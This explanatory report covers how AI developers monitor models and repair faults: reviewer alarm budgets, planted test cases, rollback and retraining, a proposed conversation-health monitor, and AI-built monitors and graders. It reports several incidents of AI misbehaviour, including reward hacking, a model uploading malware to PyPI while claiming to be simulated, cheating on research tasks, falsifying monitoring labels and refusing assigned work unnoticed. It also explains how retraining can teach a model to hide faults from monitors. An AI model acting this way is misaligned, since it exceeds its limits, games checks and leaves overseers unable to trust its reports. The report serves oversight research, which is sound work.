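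Companies' published figures don't yet cover this whole path. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of them reach human review. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript its employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks still flagged after each stage, the share of model outputs they monitor, and the delay between an attack and its detection.

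A developer can also test its monitors on a model it has deliberately made worse. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where it could earn reward by cheating, then ran its routine training monitors over the results. The monitors raised significant or severe flags for 97% of the environments in which the model cheated at least 1% of the time, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). That figure probably overstates how well the monitors detect unfamiliar cheating, because Anthropic had chosen some of the environments after its monitoring caught cheating there, and the cheating was explicit in the model's chain of thought.

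Planted cases take skill to write, because reviewers will soon recognise crude ones. Somebody outside the review team has to keep a list of them, so that a planted case doesn't set off a real emergency. The cases also have to stay out of the training data, where they would serve as examples of misbehaviour.

### An alarm budget

Suppose a developer runs a million episodes a day and ten of them are bad. A monitor that misses 20% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones will produce about 1,000 false alarms and eight correct ones a day. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing every flagged episode takes 168 hours a day, which is the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

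| What people read | Reviews per day | Hours per day | Bad episodes they see per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged episode | 1,008 | 168 | 8 |
| A random 100 flagged episodes | 100 | 17 | 0.8 |
| Flagged episodes that a further filter keeps | 57 | 9.5 | 7.2 |

The filter in the last row is another monitor that removes 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real cases. These figures are optimistic because different monitors will often flag the same innocent episodes.

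Random sampling may be enough to detect a persistent habit. Reviewers who read 100 of the flagged episodes each day have a 57% chance of seeing at least one real case in a day and a more than 99% chance over a week. But sampling is a poor defence against a single act that does serious damage.

False alarms also make reviewers less careful. In this example, a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right 99% of the time. Someone reading the flagged episodes in random order would spend more than 18 hours on about 111 false alarms before reaching a real case. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares monitoring methods by a similar measure, the number of actions a reviewer inspects before finding the first confirmed misbehaviour. A channel can reduce that number by putting the most suspicious cases first.

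Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed training environments in use for longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A second person could also reread a random sample of dismissed cases without seeing the original decision. In the example, rereading 5% of them would add about 50 reviews a day.

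An investigation of four real incidents shows how much filtering a channel may need. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan passed 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude for closer review. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read them.

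The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of them because it left out some transcripts in which the model had internet access.

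### Fixing the fault without training away the alarm

When a channel detects something serious, the developer should stop the affected work and preserve the evidence before changing the model. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026, found signs of possible internet access, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The developer should also keep a copy of the faulty model to test whether its monitors have improved.

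The simplest repair is to retrain until the alarm stops, but this selects for models that don't set off the alarm, which makes the alarm part of the training loop. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of hiding it from the monitor and a 70% chance of changing nothing. When the alarm stops, there is a one-in-three chance that the fault is still there.

Other repairs depend less on the monitor. OpenAI used all four of the repairs in this table across the goblin and sycophancy cases.

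| Repair | What can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reward, data or environment that caused the fault | Anything the current model has already learned | Finding the cause, which may not be possible |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The cause, and any drift that began before that version | Losing good changes made since then |
| Filter the training data | Bad examples that the filter misses | Losing useful data |
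| Patch the prompt | The fault in the model's weights | The symptom becomes harder to see |

Rolling back works best when the developer also removes the cause of the problem. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version that hadn't learned these habits. If Anthropic had only rolled back, the model would probably have learned them again from the unchanged environments.

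The last version before the alarm is often a bad choice for a rollback. In the earlier praise example, if an alarm goes off in round five, the round-four model already praises users in 1.6% of its answers, about 16 times the original rate. The developer should test several saved versions against the fixed reference to find when the rise began.

Removing the cause can be a large job. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month to rebuild the system behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat. Each had to be fixed and recertified before returning to training. The cause can also be hard to find. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched its models and training data for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which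 a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It found no definitive root cause.

When a developer knows which environment is faulty, it is safer to delete all of its episodes than only those the monitor flagged. Deleting only the flagged episodes leaves the cheating that the monitor can't detect, as in the earlier example of filtered transcripts. However, deleting every episode also discards the honest ones.

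A similar problem arises when a monitor interrupts training. Anthropic now uses a classifier that stops risky actions in some of its training environments, and has modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. One way to avoid that incentive would be to leave interrupted episodes out of the update, so that the model gets no penalty for being caught. But training could still reward cheating that the classifier misses, so the environment needs fixing as well.

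Patching the prompt is the quickest fix and the easiest to undo, which makes it useful while developers work on a better repair. The channel should keep testing the model without the patch, or it will only measure how well the patch works.

### Using a fresh channel to judge the repair

If a repaired model passes the monitor whose alarm prompted the repair, that is weak evidence that the repair worked. In the retraining example, suppose a monitor the developer hasn't used before catches 80% of the faults that the original monitor now misses. If the repaired model passes both, the chance that it still has the fault falls from 33% to 9%. If the model fails and the developer studies the failures to design the next repair, the new monitor will also need fresh cases or a replacement.

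The additional channel should use different evidence where possible. When Anthropic tested new monitors on transcripts of the incidents, the monitors that read the chain of thought missed the most worrying incident. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code, while repeatedly claiming to be in a simulation, and the monitors treated this claim as true. A record of the addresses the model contacted would have been evidence that it was on the real internet, whatever it wrote.

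Testing behaviour beyond the case that prompted the alarm is also important. After the release of Claude 4, Anthropic didn't know at first which repairs would work outside the scenarios it had caught. Following the 2026 incidents, it rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 case as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models also did better on a held-out test of biased reasoning. The two tests agree, which is good evidence of improvement. But 30% is still a high rate, and Anthropic is cautious about it because the models always said before doing harm that they thought the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

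### Horrocks's proposal for reading long exchanges

Some drift shows up only over a long series of conversations between one person and an AI system. *Exchange-Health Monitoring for Human–AI Systems* (Horrocks, 2026) proposes a monitor for problems such as growing flattery and dependency. These problems aren't tied to a topic that a content filter could detect, and the people involved may not notice them because the conversations gradually change what they consider normal.

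The design has two readers, both running on local computers. A session reader checks single conversations as they happen. A trajectory reader periodically examines a longer history, including whatever the AI system has stored in memory. Horrocks published the design to stop anyone from patenting it, and it remains untested. The design has four rules, each with a drawback.

The rule against training feedback keeps the readings causally separate from the model, but it also prevents developers from using the most realistic examples of dependency to train a better model. They would have to recreate the problem with other data. Even then, a developer who changes the training recipe after learning what the reader flags lets some information from the readings into training, so the rule needs to specify what developers may learn.

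Horrocks also requires a human-closed loop, in which a person, not the software, decides what to do about a reading. This guards against automatic mistakes but takes time. If a service has a million regular users and the reader wrongly flags 0.1% of them each week, people have to review 1,000 private histories a week. Asking the users instead would protect their privacy, but the proposal assumes that they are badly placed to judge.

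A public criterion lets users and researchers see what the reader counts as unhealthy and argue about it. Developers can read it too, and could train a model to meet the wording while encouraging dependency in other ways. The channel could publish the criterion and keep its test conversations private, though outsiders would then find it harder to check how the channel applies the criterion.

To be fully auditable, a monitor must keep records that let someone else check each decision. For this monitor, those records would include months or years of intimate conversations. Storing them on local computers reduces the risk of one enormous theft, but it makes audits harder, and a computer's owner may be able to edit its logs.

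A fair trial could start with long conversations written to become gradually more flattering, mixed with ordinary friendly ones. Researchers would measure how early the reader detects the change and how often it flags the friendly ones by mistake. They would also have to test whether intervening helps, because a warning about dependency might just annoy people or drive them to a service without a monitor.

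### When AI systems build the graders and monitors

AI systems can read far more transcripts than people can, and they are also starting to design repairs. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tested it, then repeated these steps. Its methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen during the research.

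In a test closer to commercial training, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, so a repair that looks successful could still wear off later in the loop.

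The AI researchers sometimes cheated, for example by fetching the answers to a test or reporting only their best results. Opus 4.8, acting as a monitor, found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Claude still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. But the count comes without an independent estimate of the monitor's miss rate. If the monitor missed half, the true number is about 78.

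AI-built tools may also be too similar to check one another. Of Claude's proposals for reducing sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A hundred monitors written by one model could be just as similar. If the same model also writes the grader, the monitors and the grader may share a misunderstanding. People can test for this by labelling some cases themselves before they see either program's output. A misunderstanding that affects 5% of cases should show up in about ten of 200 labelled cases.

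The people in charge also have to keep reading some of the original work. Anthropic's published case studies include frontier models falsifying labels meant for AI monitoring. A news report carried by the investment platform Webull says Claude agents at Anthropic refused parts of an assigned task and that nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. A developer that lets one AI system write the grader, the monitor and the progress report could miss such a refusal for much longer. It would be safer to have people or another developer's model write the planted cases, and to keep the answers where the system that builds the monitor can't read them.
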